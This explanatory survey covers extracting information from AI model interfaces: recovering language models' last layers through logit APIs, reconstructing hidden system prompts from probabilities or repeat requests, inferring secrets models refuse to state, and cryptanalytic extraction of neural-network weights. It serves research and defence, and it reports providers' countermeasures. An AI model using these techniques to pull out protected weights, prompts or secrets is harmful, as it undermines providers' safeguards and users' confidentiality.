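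Rounding complicates the calculation, because rounded answers are never exact combinations of one another. Researchers therefore compute the answers' singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the h-th, because the rest reflect only rounding errors. When Carlini and colleagues queried Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with the number of queries and then levelled off at about 2,048.

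### What the 2024 studies recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models. For five of them, their estimate of the width was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757, although the true width is 768, because the model's hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions at its usual precision. Rank therefore gives a lower limit on the width. After they chose the best-fitting G, the last layers they recovered had typical errors of 0.00003 to 0.0006 per weight, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix.

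They then studied five commercial models with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's interface showed the log-probabilities of only five tokens at a time, but customers could add to the scores of chosen tokens to bring any token into the top five. The researchers did this repeatedly to reconstruct full sets of scores.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer | Typical error |
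|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers chose not to extract the last layers of the three newer models, to keep those weights secure.

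Most language models rescale the hidden vector just before the last layer with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and the method can also be identified from the scores. LayerNorm centres the vector as well, which removes one dimension of variation. When the researchers subtracted the average answer from each answer, the rank fell by one for models with LayerNorm and stayed the same for those with RMSNorm. By this test, ada and babbage both used LayerNorm.

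Finlayson and colleagues worked on the same problem independently and collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They put the cost at under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the researchers guessed a true width of 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two. Faulty answers can only raise the rank, and about 500 of them would explain the difference. OpenAI had not published the width.

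A model's output scores occupy a space that auditors can use as a signature of the model. In one test, an output from one training checkpoint of the small open model Pythia 70M fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. If a commercial model's scores change while its space stays the same, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes, the last layer has changed too. A customer could use this to detect an unannounced update or to identify a company that resells an open model as its own.

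### How close did they come to the counting bound?

Carlini and colleagues also considered a service that returns only the highest-scoring token but lets customers adjust the scores of 300 tokens. Each answer is then one of about 300 tokens and carries at most 8.2 bits. If the scores are independent and evenly spread over a range of 100, recovering each one to 18 bits of precision takes at least 3.0 queries. Their best method took 3.7. Hiding the probabilities therefore does little to protect them if the observer can adjust the scores, because the observer can choose queries whose answers carry close to the maximum amount of information.

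The scores can no longer be treated as independent once the observer knows the space they lie in. For a new prompt, the observer then needs only h scores to calculate the rest. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo with five visible log-probabilities, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this cuts the queries needed for a full set of scores from 20,000 to 800. The counting bound still holds, but the true entropy of the scores is much lower than it would be if they were independent.

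### What no number of answers can settle

The unknown matrix G in the toy example reflects a real limit. Suppose a company replaced W with W·G and changed the earlier layers so that every hidden vector g(p) became G⁻¹·g(p). The scores would be

(W·G)·(G⁻¹·g(p)) = W·g(p),

which is what they were before. An observer could send every possible prompt and still not know which version the company had stored.

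The remaining freedom depends on whether the earlier layers can compensate for the change. Carlini and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, these layers can compensate for any invertible matrix G. With normalisation, their proof covers only rotations and reflections, which preserve the length of the hidden vector. For a hidden vector of width h, a general G has h² free numbers and a rotation has about half as many. At a width of 4,096, a rotation leaves about 8.4 million numbers undetermined, compared with 410 million in the last layer.

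In practice, the researchers could not even narrow G down to a rotation for the commercial models. That requires solving a system of equations with h(h + 1)/2 unknowns, already more than 500,000 for ada, and they knew no efficient way to do it.

If the service returns probabilities instead of logits, the observer also cannot detect a vector added to every row of W, because this shifts every logit by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

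Prior knowledge can reduce these ambiguities. Companies often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, so nearly every choice of G would produce values that the format does not allow. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an observer might use this to recover W almost exactly, although the general problem is NP-hard. Even then, the order of the h hidden coordinates would stay unknown, because reordering them consistently throughout the model does not change its outputs.

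### Billions of bits about one layer

To recover the last layer of a model with a width of 4,096, an observer needs 4,096 independent sets of scores. If each set contains 100,000 scores of 16 bits, the total is 6.6 billion bits. Finlayson and colleagues note that models of this width usually have about 7 billion parameters, which take up 112 billion bits at the same precision. The observer's scores amount to about 6 percent of that size, and all of them describe the last layer.

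After that, each new set of scores still appears to contain 1.6 million bits, but it gives the observer only the 4,096 coordinates of a new hidden vector, or at most about 65,000 bits. Those coordinates depend on all the earlier layers, so they carry information about the rest of the model. But Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for recovering a second layer, because the earlier layers are not linear.

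A model's width takes about a dozen bits to write down, but finding it for GPT-3.5 took millions of queries, and competitors may find it more useful than the last layer's 410 million scrambled weights. A company that tracks only the total number of bits it sends out therefore cannot tell which parts of its model are exposed.

### How services responded

The two groups disagreed about what companies should do. Carlini and colleagues recommended defences such as removing score adjustments, adding noise, or refusing queries that combine adjustments with log-probabilities. They also showed that a company could disguise a model's width by adding small random directions to the last layer, which made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide. Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefit to auditors outweighed the harm to companies, since knowing the last layer would not help a competitor much.

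OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped letting score adjustments affect the reported log-probabilities, which blocked the most efficient methods. The slower method that uses only the highest-scoring token remained possible wherever customers could still adjust scores.

In 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its interfaces, still listed score adjustments, but support varies by model. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can return log-probabilities when reasoning is off. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra cannot, because their reasoning is always on. In the developers' forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one customer reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a log-probability for one token but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives.

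### Recovering hidden prompts from probabilities

The counting bound gives a hidden prompt very little protection. A prompt of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds at most 958 bits. One full set of next-token probabilities from a model of width 4,096 can carry almost 70 times as much, and even 64 tokens of plain text could hold the whole prompt.

In *Language Model Inversion* (2024), Morris, Zhao and colleagues showed that a model's next-token probabilities retain much of the prompt. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities fell towards zero as the distance from the replaced word grew, but many of the bits in the stored scores still differed, mostly for tokens the model would almost never choose.

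An observer who sees only sampled text can hardly use small differences in a model's output probabilities. If the relative entropy between two candidate prompts is 0.0001 bits per sampled token, the bound for two candidates implies that the observer needs at least about 65,000 sampled tokens to tell them apart with a 1 percent error rate. An observer who sees all the probabilities can detect the difference in one answer.

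Morris and colleagues then trained a second model, an inverter, on 2.3 million prompts and the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave for the first token after each. Given one set of 32,000 probabilities per prompt, the inverter recovered 27 percent of unseen test prompts exactly. For the chat version of Llama 2, the share was 23 percent, while an inverter trained on the model's written replies recovered none exactly.

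That zero is due more to the inverter than to the text. A text-only method that Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov published later in 2024 recovered 21 percent of the same kind of prompts from the chat model and 41 percent from the original Llama 2, according to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025).

Nazir and colleagues used the low-dimensional structure to extract more information from the probabilities. Because h numbers determine a full set of scores, their method, PILS, needs only about h log-probabilities per token. This made it practical to use log-probabilities from many tokens of the model's reply instead of just the first. The table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat.

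| Method | What it reads | General instructions | Coding requests | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities for one token | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text only | 21% | 17% | 1% |
| PILS | Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51% | 60% | 13% |

PILS recovered only 24 percent of the general instructions when it read probabilities for one token, so most of the gain came from reading them for later tokens in the reply. Chat models often paraphrase a request as they answer it, and PILS could recover some words of the prompt only when this happened. In one example, the word "fear" in the reply allowed it to recover "afraid" from the prompt.

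These inverters trained on about two million prompts, and the general instructions in the test came from the same collection, so for them the test prompts had far less than 958 bits of entropy. Real system prompts were much harder to recover. On one set, PILS scored 38 percent on a standard measure of word overlap with the original, compared with 25 percent for the text-only method. On another set, PILS scored 34 percent and the text-only method 32 percent.

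PILS also lost its advantage when the target model differed from the one used in training. On Mistral 7B Instruct, PILS scored 38 percent on the same measure for general instructions, and the text-only method scored 61 percent. Nazir and colleagues suggest that their inverter learns features specific to one model's probabilities, while an inverter given only text has to learn more general features.

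Asking a model to repeat its prompt can recover more prompts than a method that uses probabilities. The original Llama 2 has no chat training and readily repeats what it has just read. The best of a set of simple requests to repeat the prompt recovered 62 percent of coding prompts from its text alone, while PILS, which uses probabilities, recovered 48 percent. None of those requests recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version.

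### Reading secrets in ordinary replies

Even when a provider hides all token probabilities, a model's text may leak a short secret that the model refuses to state. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a random number of one to eight digits and instructed them never to reveal it. The models refused all direct requests for the number. The researchers then sent harmless requests, such as one for a list of random numbers of the same length, and tried to work out the secret from the replies, using only text sampled at a temperature of 1.

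The experiment used 1,000 secrets for each model and secret length, with ten replies collected per request. Small language models were trained on nine tenths of this data to predict the digits, then tested on the rest. With two-digit secrets, the best predictors were right every time for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they predicted the whole secret correctly 82 percent of the time for Claude and 44 percent for Gemini, compared with 0.01 percent by chance. With eight digits, the best predictor got 41 percent of individual digits right, compared with 10 percent by chance.

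These figures are for the most successful combination of request and predictor for each model and secret length. The researchers chose each combination by its results on about 100 test secrets, so a new test would probably give somewhat lower figures. The observer has to know which model is in use and how long the secret is. Requests for numbers leaked the most, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

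Fairoze and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty their predictors left. A random two-digit number has 6.64 bits of entropy, and the predictors reduced this to 2.06 for Claude and 0.54 for Gemini. These figures understate the leakage because they include the predictor's lack of confidence as well as any real uncertainty about the number. A predictor that is always right leaves no real uncertainty, even if it gives the correct number a probability below 1.

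GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast kept more than 6.5 of the 6.64 bits. According to the paper, neither leaked anything at four digits or more. But it also reports that predictors found the first of eight digits more than 30 percent of the time for seven of the eight models, and Grok 4.1 Fast must be one of those seven.

The researchers' explanation is that the models avoid the number they have to protect. Suppose a model lists random two-digit numbers but always leaves out the secret. The first number on the list rules out one of the hundred candidates and yields 0.014 bits. After about 510 numbers, on average, every number except the secret has appeared. Real models distort their output in other ways too, so a trained predictor can need far fewer numbers to identify the secret.

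Several results fit this account. When the researchers put other numbers of the same length beside the secret, they could recover only the protected one. Stronger instructions to keep the secret made Claude leak more, and accuracy per digit rose from 5 percent with the shortest wording to 64 percent with the most detailed. But avoidance does not explain everything, because Claude avoided its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 did and still leaked more.

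Personal information is harder to infer from ordinary text. In a second experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of facts about one fictional user. They then tried to tell from its replies to routine tasks whether a given fact had been included. Their classifier classified 64 percent of included facts and 32 percent of omitted facts as present. If a fact is equally likely to be included or omitted, the classifier is right 66 percent of the time, and each classification provides about 0.07 bits. When a language model checked only for explicit mentions, the gap between the rates for included and omitted facts was 6 percentage points instead of 32.

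The replies would leak nothing if their probabilities were the same whatever the secret was. When the secret is a short number, Fairoze and colleagues suggest training the model to produce it exactly as often as any other value. They do not know how to do this for secrets in free text, because nobody can list all the alternatives. A company can also keep the secret out of the model's context. That works for a password that a separate program can enter, but an assistant that manages someone's calendar has to read the calendar.

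## Do continuous inputs let an observer learn faster?

Suppose a classifier reports whether a number lies above a hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and an observer thinks every position of the threshold is equally likely. If the classifier accepts any real number, the observer can query 0.5 first and then repeatedly query the midpoint of the remaining range. Each answer yields a full bit, so 20 answers locate the threshold to within about one part in a million.

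Now suppose the service accepts only ten numbers. These split the range into 11 gaps, and the answers can show which gap holds the threshold but not where in that gap it lies. The observer can therefore learn at most log₂(11), or about 3.5, bits, however many queries they send. They may learn much less if the numbers are poorly placed. If the ten numbers are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10, the best first query yields 0.47 bits and all ten together yield only 0.80, because the threshold is above 0.10 nine times out of ten.

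The form and precision of the input don't change the limit of one bit per answer, but they affect how quickly the observer learns and how much they can learn in total. If the service rounded every number to three decimals, for example, the observer could learn just under 10 bits in total.

### How bends reveal weights

A neural network contains many hidden thresholds. Most research on recovering them concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds its weighted inputs to a constant called the bias, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As an input changes, the network's output therefore follows a straight line that bends where a unit switches on or off.

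Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y. One of its units computes 2x + 3y − 6, and the network adds five times that unit's output to its score. The unit switches where 2x + 3y = 6. Across this line, the slope of the score changes by 5 × 2 = 10 in the x direction and 5 × 3 = 15 in the y direction. An observer can measure the slopes by comparing the scores of inputs that differ very slightly. The changes in slope give the ratio of the unit's weights, 2 to 3, and the position of the line then gives the bias.

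The observer can't determine the scale of the weights, because a unit with weights and bias twice as large and half the effect on the score would produce the same outputs. The order in which the company stored the units also stays unknown. A working copy requires neither, but it does require the correct sign for each unit. Units that compute 2x + 3y − 6 and −2x − 3y + 6 switch between on and off at the same line and cause the same change of slope, but each is on where the other is off, so the observer needs further evidence to tell them apart. After recovering the first layer, the observer can calculate its output for any input and apply the same principle to the next layer.

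All this depends on being able to choose the inputs. Blum and Rivest proved in 1993 that, given a fixed list of inputs and outputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether even a three-unit network could have produced them (recounted in Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*). Also in the 1990s, Fefferman proved that the complete set of outputs of another kind of network determines its weights, up to symmetries, but his proof gave no practical way to find them.

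### Recovery from full scores

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared extracting a model to finding a cipher's key by choosing what it encrypts. They recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters in about 3 million queries. The copy's score differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003 on any input in the normal range.

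The method used about 30 queries per parameter. Each answer was a 64-bit number, long enough to hold a whole parameter, so this was about 30 times the minimum that the counting bound allows. For a network with 210 parameters, it needed about 65,000 queries, while an earlier method by Rolnick and Kording needed about 4 million. Both methods had the same limit on information per answer, so the reduction came from better queries and better analysis.

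The 2020 method found the signs largely by trying combinations, which double in number with each additional unit. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced this search with a test of how much the score changes with the input on either side of a bend. For a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters, the new techniques took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

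*Navigating the Deep* (2025) reported that recovering the weights up to sign had so far worked on at most three layers. In deeper networks, the observer can easily mistake bends from later layers for bends from the layer under study, and may have too few equations to solve for a unit's weights. The paper introduced ways around both problems and extended the whole method to deeper networks.

These methods require the observer to know the network's architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement for convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights across an image. The positions of the zeros among the recovered weights reveal the size of the grid and how far it moves at each step. Finding the architecture this way took only a few additional queries.

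### Recovery from labels alone

If a service returns only hard labels, an observer can't measure the slopes directly. The observer can still use the halving search from the threshold example to find the decision boundary, where the label changes from, say, "dog" to "car". In a ReLU network, this boundary is flat except where it bends at points where a unit switches on or off. An observer who measures the boundary's direction on both sides of enough bends can work out the weights.

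Measuring the boundary is slow because each label carries at most one bit with two classes or 3.3 bits with ten, and the observer has to locate it precisely in every input direction.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) described the first such method for ReLU networks. The method needed exponential time, and its targets had at most four hidden units. At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a method whose number of queries and running time grow polynomially with the size of the network. They tested it on an image classifier with 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters, and usually recovered the weights to 18 bits or more.

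The test did not show that an output-only observer could do the same. To save time, the researchers calculated the boundary's direction from the model's internals. They also skipped sorting the bends by unit, which they estimated would take weeks, and gave the method perfect copies of the earlier layers when it worked on later ones.

In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,000 bends in about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the older method. Using labels alone, they recovered the weights, up to sign, of the first two layers of a network with 64 units per layer and of 26 units in the third. The first layer took 21 million queries, the second 1.8 billion, and the 26 units in the third 4.9 billion.

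Chen and colleagues also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with 2.1 billion queries that returned only labels. An earlier method that used full scores needed 164 million. Ten 64-bit scores can carry almost 200 times as many bits as one of ten labels, but the label method needed only 13 times as many queries. The full-score method therefore used a much smaller share of the bits its answers could carry.

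### Units that almost never switch

To recover a unit, an observer has to find bends where it switches. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argued that the Eurocrypt method is not always polynomial because some units hardly ever switch. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 units in each hidden layer to classify digits and clothing, then measured how often the most one-sided units in each layer left their usual state. This probability fell exponentially with depth. A unit's share of the bends was proportional to how often it switched. If a unit switches off for only one random input in a trillion, finding one of its bends may take on the order of a trillion attempts.

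An observer can leave out a unit that is almost always off with little harm, because it rarely affects the output. Leaving out a unit that is almost always on introduces errors into the later layers, because it affects nearly every output. If a unit stays on for every permitted input, no number of queries can reveal its individual weights, just as none can locate a threshold between two of the ten permitted numbers.

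Ito and colleagues also proposed a remedy. A unit that is always on passes on its weighted sum, so its weights merge with those of the next layer, and the observer can recover the combined effect from that layer's bends. The copy then agrees with the original unless one of these units changes state. The objection therefore defeats the claim that the method recovers every ReLU network exactly in polynomial time, but an observer who only wants a good copy may not need the missing bends.

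### A complete extraction from labels

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reported the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had already added a labels-only demonstration to their paper, but they used an artificial network whose specially arranged weights made the signs easier to find.

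The main advance is in recovering the signs. The Eurocrypt method follows the decision boundary away from a bend in both directions until a later unit switches, which tends to happen sooner on the side where the unit under study is on. This takes 100 to 1,000 bends per unit and many further queries. The new method only compares the boundary's directions on the two sides of bends already measured. In a noise-free test with 50 bends per unit, it got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the older method. It sent no further queries, so the transcript already contained the information about the signs.

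The targets were four small networks, with 16 units in each of four or six hidden layers, that classify images of digits or clothing. Ito and colleagues recovered every unit except those active on at most 1 percent of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 percent of 100,000 test inputs, but these were random noise, so the figures do not directly show how often the copies would agree on real images.

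The table compares the cost with that of the 2020 method.

| Hidden layers | Observer sees | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with 40 and 20 units | Full score | 4,020 | 370,000 | 92 |
| One, with 128 units | Full score | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 30 |
| Four, with 16 units each | Hard label | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
| Six, with 16 units each | Hard label | 14,090 | 106 billion | 7.5 million |

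The two extra layers in the last row add only 544 parameters, but the researchers collected 20 times as many bends for the deeper networks. Even the four-layer extraction used more than 75,000 times as many answers as the counting bound. Its 13,546 parameters take 230,000 bits to write down at 17 bits each, roughly the precision achieved, and labels with ten possible values could carry that in about 70,000 answers.

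### Why language models have resisted these methods

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues, who recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, listed five reasons why the methods for ReLU networks did not scale to production language models. A soft-prompt interface would directly remove only one of them.

| Obstacle | Would soft prompts remove it? |
|---|---|
| The model accepts only tokens | Yes |
| Its units are not ReLUs | No |
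| It contains attention, normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | No, but they make these parts easier to probe |
| It is far larger than any network recovered so far | No |
| Its outputs have limited precision | No |

With a soft prompt, an observer could measure a slope by changing one number in a vector by a tiny amount, but an observer limited to tokens cannot make such a small change to "cat". Still, there are enormously many possible text prompts, compared with only ten permitted numbers, and the answers to all of them might together determine a great deal about the weights. The difficulty is finding prompts that isolate a few weights at a time.

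Vector inputs make a simple form of attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, easy to recover. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, studied a single attention head that reads vectors of d numbers and returns one number. If a query contains only one vector, all the attention goes to it and the head returns a weighted sum of its entries, so an observer can learn those d weights with d queries.

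If a query contains two vectors, the answer is a mixture of two values that the observer can now calculate, so the observer can work out the proportions. For instance, a share of 88 percent for one vector means its attention score is 2 points higher than the other's. Each difference gives a linear equation in the d² unknown attention weights, and d² suitable queries determine them all. At a width of 4,096, that is about 17 million queries. If the weight matrix has a low rank r, as it usually does in practice, the number of queries grows with r × d instead.

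Bhattamishra and colleagues also adapted the method to yes-or-no answers, using a halving search and somewhat stronger assumptions. But they proved that with several heads, different weights can produce identical outputs, so an observer cannot always recover the weights.

In December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong went much further in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. A transformer block is the structure that language models stack many times. Theirs included several attention heads, normalisation, residual connections and a feed-forward network, which they tested with both ReLU and SwiGLU, a smoother alternative. They recovered the combinations of weights that determine the block's outputs, since the separate attention matrices are not identifiable. The largest block had just over a million parameters.

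The largest extractions took 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter, far fewer than the 30 used in 2020. But each answer was a vector of 256 numbers, so the observer received about 67 to 120 numbers for every parameter. The copies' outputs were accurate to about 15 digits when the original computed in 64-bit arithmetic. In the two 16-bit formats tested, the errors were at most about 0.1 and 0.8 percent.

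Neither attention nor a smooth activation function prevents recovery of a single block that accepts and returns vectors. Depth and size remain serious obstacles. The recovered blocks were synthetic, and in a production model an observer would see each block only through all the others. Zheng and colleagues describe work from November 2026 in which Lin and colleagues recovered models with several layers. Those models were small and synthetic, the calculations used 128-bit arithmetic, and the observer saw the final vector at every position.

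The effect of limited precision depends on where the rounding happens. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites the hard-label results as evidence that rounding the outputs does not generally prevent extraction. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) objects that the methods for ReLU networks typically rely on the model computing in 64-bit arithmetic, and so do not apply to its larger 16-bit networks. These positions are compatible because an observer can precisely locate the decision boundary of a network that computes precisely, even from coarse labels, whereas rounding inside the network blurs the boundary itself. Zheng and colleagues' 16-bit results suggest that this blur makes a copy less accurate but need not prevent copying, at least for a single block with rich answers.

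Random sampling can make the measurements much less precise. If a small change to a soft prompt raises the probability of "yes" from 50 to 50.1 percent, an observer who sees only sampled text needs at least 2.2 million answers on average to tell the two probabilities apart with a 1 percent chance of error. Without log-probabilities, soft prompts would therefore be of little practical use for measuring slopes.

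### When the answer is a gradient

Some services explain a prediction by returning its gradient, which lists the slopes, so the observer does not need to compare nearby scores. In the earlier two-input network, the gradients on either side of the bend would differ by exactly (10, 15).

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) proves that the number of gradient queries needed to reconstruct a ReLU network with one hidden layer does not depend on how many inputs the network has. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) shows how exact gradients identify the weights of such a network, up to the order of its units.

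A gradient contains one number per input, so the same number of queries can give an observer far more bits about a network with a million inputs than about one with ten. For an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, a gradient in 32-bit numbers can carry 98,304 bits, compared with 32 for a score. An observer who sees only scores can estimate that gradient by comparing 3,073 of them. Seeing the gradient directly saves thousands of queries, but the observer receives about the same number of bits either way.

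A language model that returned gradients could give an observer far more bits per query than one that only accepted vectors. A one-token reply to the earlier soft prompt of 100 vectors carries at most 15 bits, but the gradient of that token's score is as large as the soft prompt, or 6.6 million bits. About 17,000 such gradients could hold as many bits as the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model, while matching that total with tokens would take at least 7.5 billion of them. A company could avoid this by training soft prompts for its customers and keeping the gradients on its own servers. If it let customers download the finished soft prompts, however, each download could carry up to 6.6 million bits.

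## Can the answers contain the information and still be useless?

Answers can completely determine a secret and still be useless to an observer with limited computing power. Mutual information measures what an observer could learn with unlimited computation, such as by testing every possible secret against the transcript. Real observers may learn far less from the same answers. How much less depends on the secret, and sometimes on whether the observer chose the questions.

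### Two answers that determine a key

Suppose a service uses AES encryption with a random 128-bit key to turn each 128-bit block it receives into another. A wrong key has about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of giving the same answer as the right one. There are almost 2¹²⁸ wrong keys, so on average about one of them still fits after one answer. After two answers, almost certainly none does, and the answers then contain all 128 bits of information about the key.

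Nobody knows a practical way to use the answers. The observer could recognise the right key by encrypting the two queries with it and comparing the results with the answers, but no publicly known method finds that key much faster than trying one key after another. A billion computers that each tested a billion keys a second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all.

Cryptographers call a function of this kind *pseudorandom*. No feasible computation can tell its answers from random ones, even if the observer chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. Cryptographers assume that AES has this property but have not proved it. An efficient algorithm for all NP problems, for instance, would find the key.

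Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic already hold answers like this, because both companies return hidden reasoning in encrypted form. English is so redundant that a wrong key would almost never turn an encrypted block into sensible sentences. If the key has 256 bits and each 8-bit character carries about 1.5 bits of information, 40 characters are enough to rule out nearly every wrong key. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore read the reasoning without sending another query. When users got Claude to decrypt such blocks and print them, they gained almost no information in Shannon's sense, but the service used its key to do a computation that they could not.

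### Hidden parity

Hidden parity is a simpler puzzle whose difficulty depends on who chooses the queries. The secret is a string of n bits. Each query marks some of the positions, and the answer is 1 if the secret has an odd number of 1s in those positions and 0 otherwise. If the secret is 1011, marking the first two positions gives 1, and marking the last two gives 0.

If the answers are exact, just over a thousand random queries are enough to reveal a thousand-bit secret. Each answer gives a linear equation in the secret bits, and a computer can quickly solve the equations by adding them together until each contains a single unknown.

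Now suppose that each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines the resulting problem as finding the secret s from pairs

(a, a·s ⊕ e),

where a is a random query, a·s is the exact answer, and e is 1 if the service flips that answer and 0 if it does not. As in the earlier example with this error rate, an answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so a thousand-bit secret requires about 1,900 answers.

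A set of 2,500 random answers is enough to determine the secret. The true secret disagrees with about 250 of them, while any other candidate disagrees with about half. The chance that any of the roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ wrong candidates disagrees with fewer than 300 is below 1 in 2¹⁷⁰. At a fixed noise level, the number of answers sufficient to determine the secret is therefore proportional to its length.

The noise makes ordinary elimination fail, because adding equations also combines their errors. The sum of two answers is right 82 percent of the time, and the sum of ten is right 55 percent of the time. To isolate one bit of a thousand-bit secret, elimination adds about 500 answers, and the probability that the result is right exceeds one half by only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

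Better algorithms use fewer equations in each sum. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes one that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. For a thousand-bit secret, it divides the positions into five blocks of 200 and groups the equations that mark the same positions in the last block. Adding one equation in a group to each of the others cancels that block. After several rounds, the algorithm reaches equations that contain a single secret bit, each built from at most 32 answers.

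Such a sum is right about 50.04 percent of the time, so a majority vote among tens of millions of them would determine the bit. But to make the groups large enough, the observer must start with around 2²⁰⁰ equations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Other block sizes reduce this number, but not by enough to make the task feasible.

For an n-bit secret, this algorithm needs 2^O(n/log n) steps and about as many answers, where O hides a constant factor. In 2005, Lyubashevsky reduced the number of answers to slightly more than n, but this raised the number of steps to 2^O(n/log log n). Both algorithms are faster than testing every secret, which takes 2ⁿ steps, but far slower than a polynomial-time algorithm.

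A similar gap exists when each query marks only a few positions. If each query marks four, the known polynomial-time algorithms need on the order of n² answers to recover an n-bit secret, according to *Hypergraph cycle enumeration for efficient inference of planted k-XOR with smooth trade-off* (2026). For a thousand-bit secret, that is about a million answers. Ten thousand are already enough to determine the secret, except that they can't distinguish it from the same secret with every bit flipped, which would give the same exact answers.

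### Is noisy parity still hard?

Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard, and AI systems overturned other unproven beliefs about hardness in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c above zero. According to computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

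Noisy parity has the same difficulty. A random query on a thousand-bit secret gives an equation involving about 500 of the bits. Splitting 2,500 such equations into short clauses in the usual way adds more than a million variables to the original thousand.

*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm that an AI found for certain structured lattice problems, on which much of the new "post-quantum" cryptography relies. These problems resemble noisy parity but use arithmetic modulo a larger number and have additional algebraic structure. The algorithm would be impractically slow even on a quantum computer, and it is not known to make noisy parity easier. In September, Kothari and colleagues still described the algorithms from 2003 and 2005 as the state of the art for noisy parity, and nobody appears to have published a faster one by early December.

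Kothari and colleagues also looked for evidence that no faster algorithm exists. When queries mark only a few positions, researchers often get such evidence by showing that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of algorithms, would take exponential time. Kothari and colleagues found that this test is unreliable when queries mark many positions. Their algorithm for certifying that no secret fits much more than half of the equations is faster than anything in the family. The main evidence for hardness is therefore that no one has found a better algorithm in two decades.

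### Asking about one bit at a time

An observer who can choose the queries can easily find the secret. They mark only the first position, so the answer is the first secret bit, with a 10 percent chance of error. They send this query 19 times, take the majority answer, and then do the same for each remaining position. For a thousand-bit secret, this takes 19,000 queries and almost no computing, and it has a 99.6 percent chance of getting every bit right.

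These questions yield less information per answer than random ones. The observer uses more than seven times as many answers as the 2,500 random ones that would determine the secret. But each answer concerns a single secret bit, so the observer only has to take the majority answer for each bit. For an observer with limited computing power, the most informative question may not be the best one.

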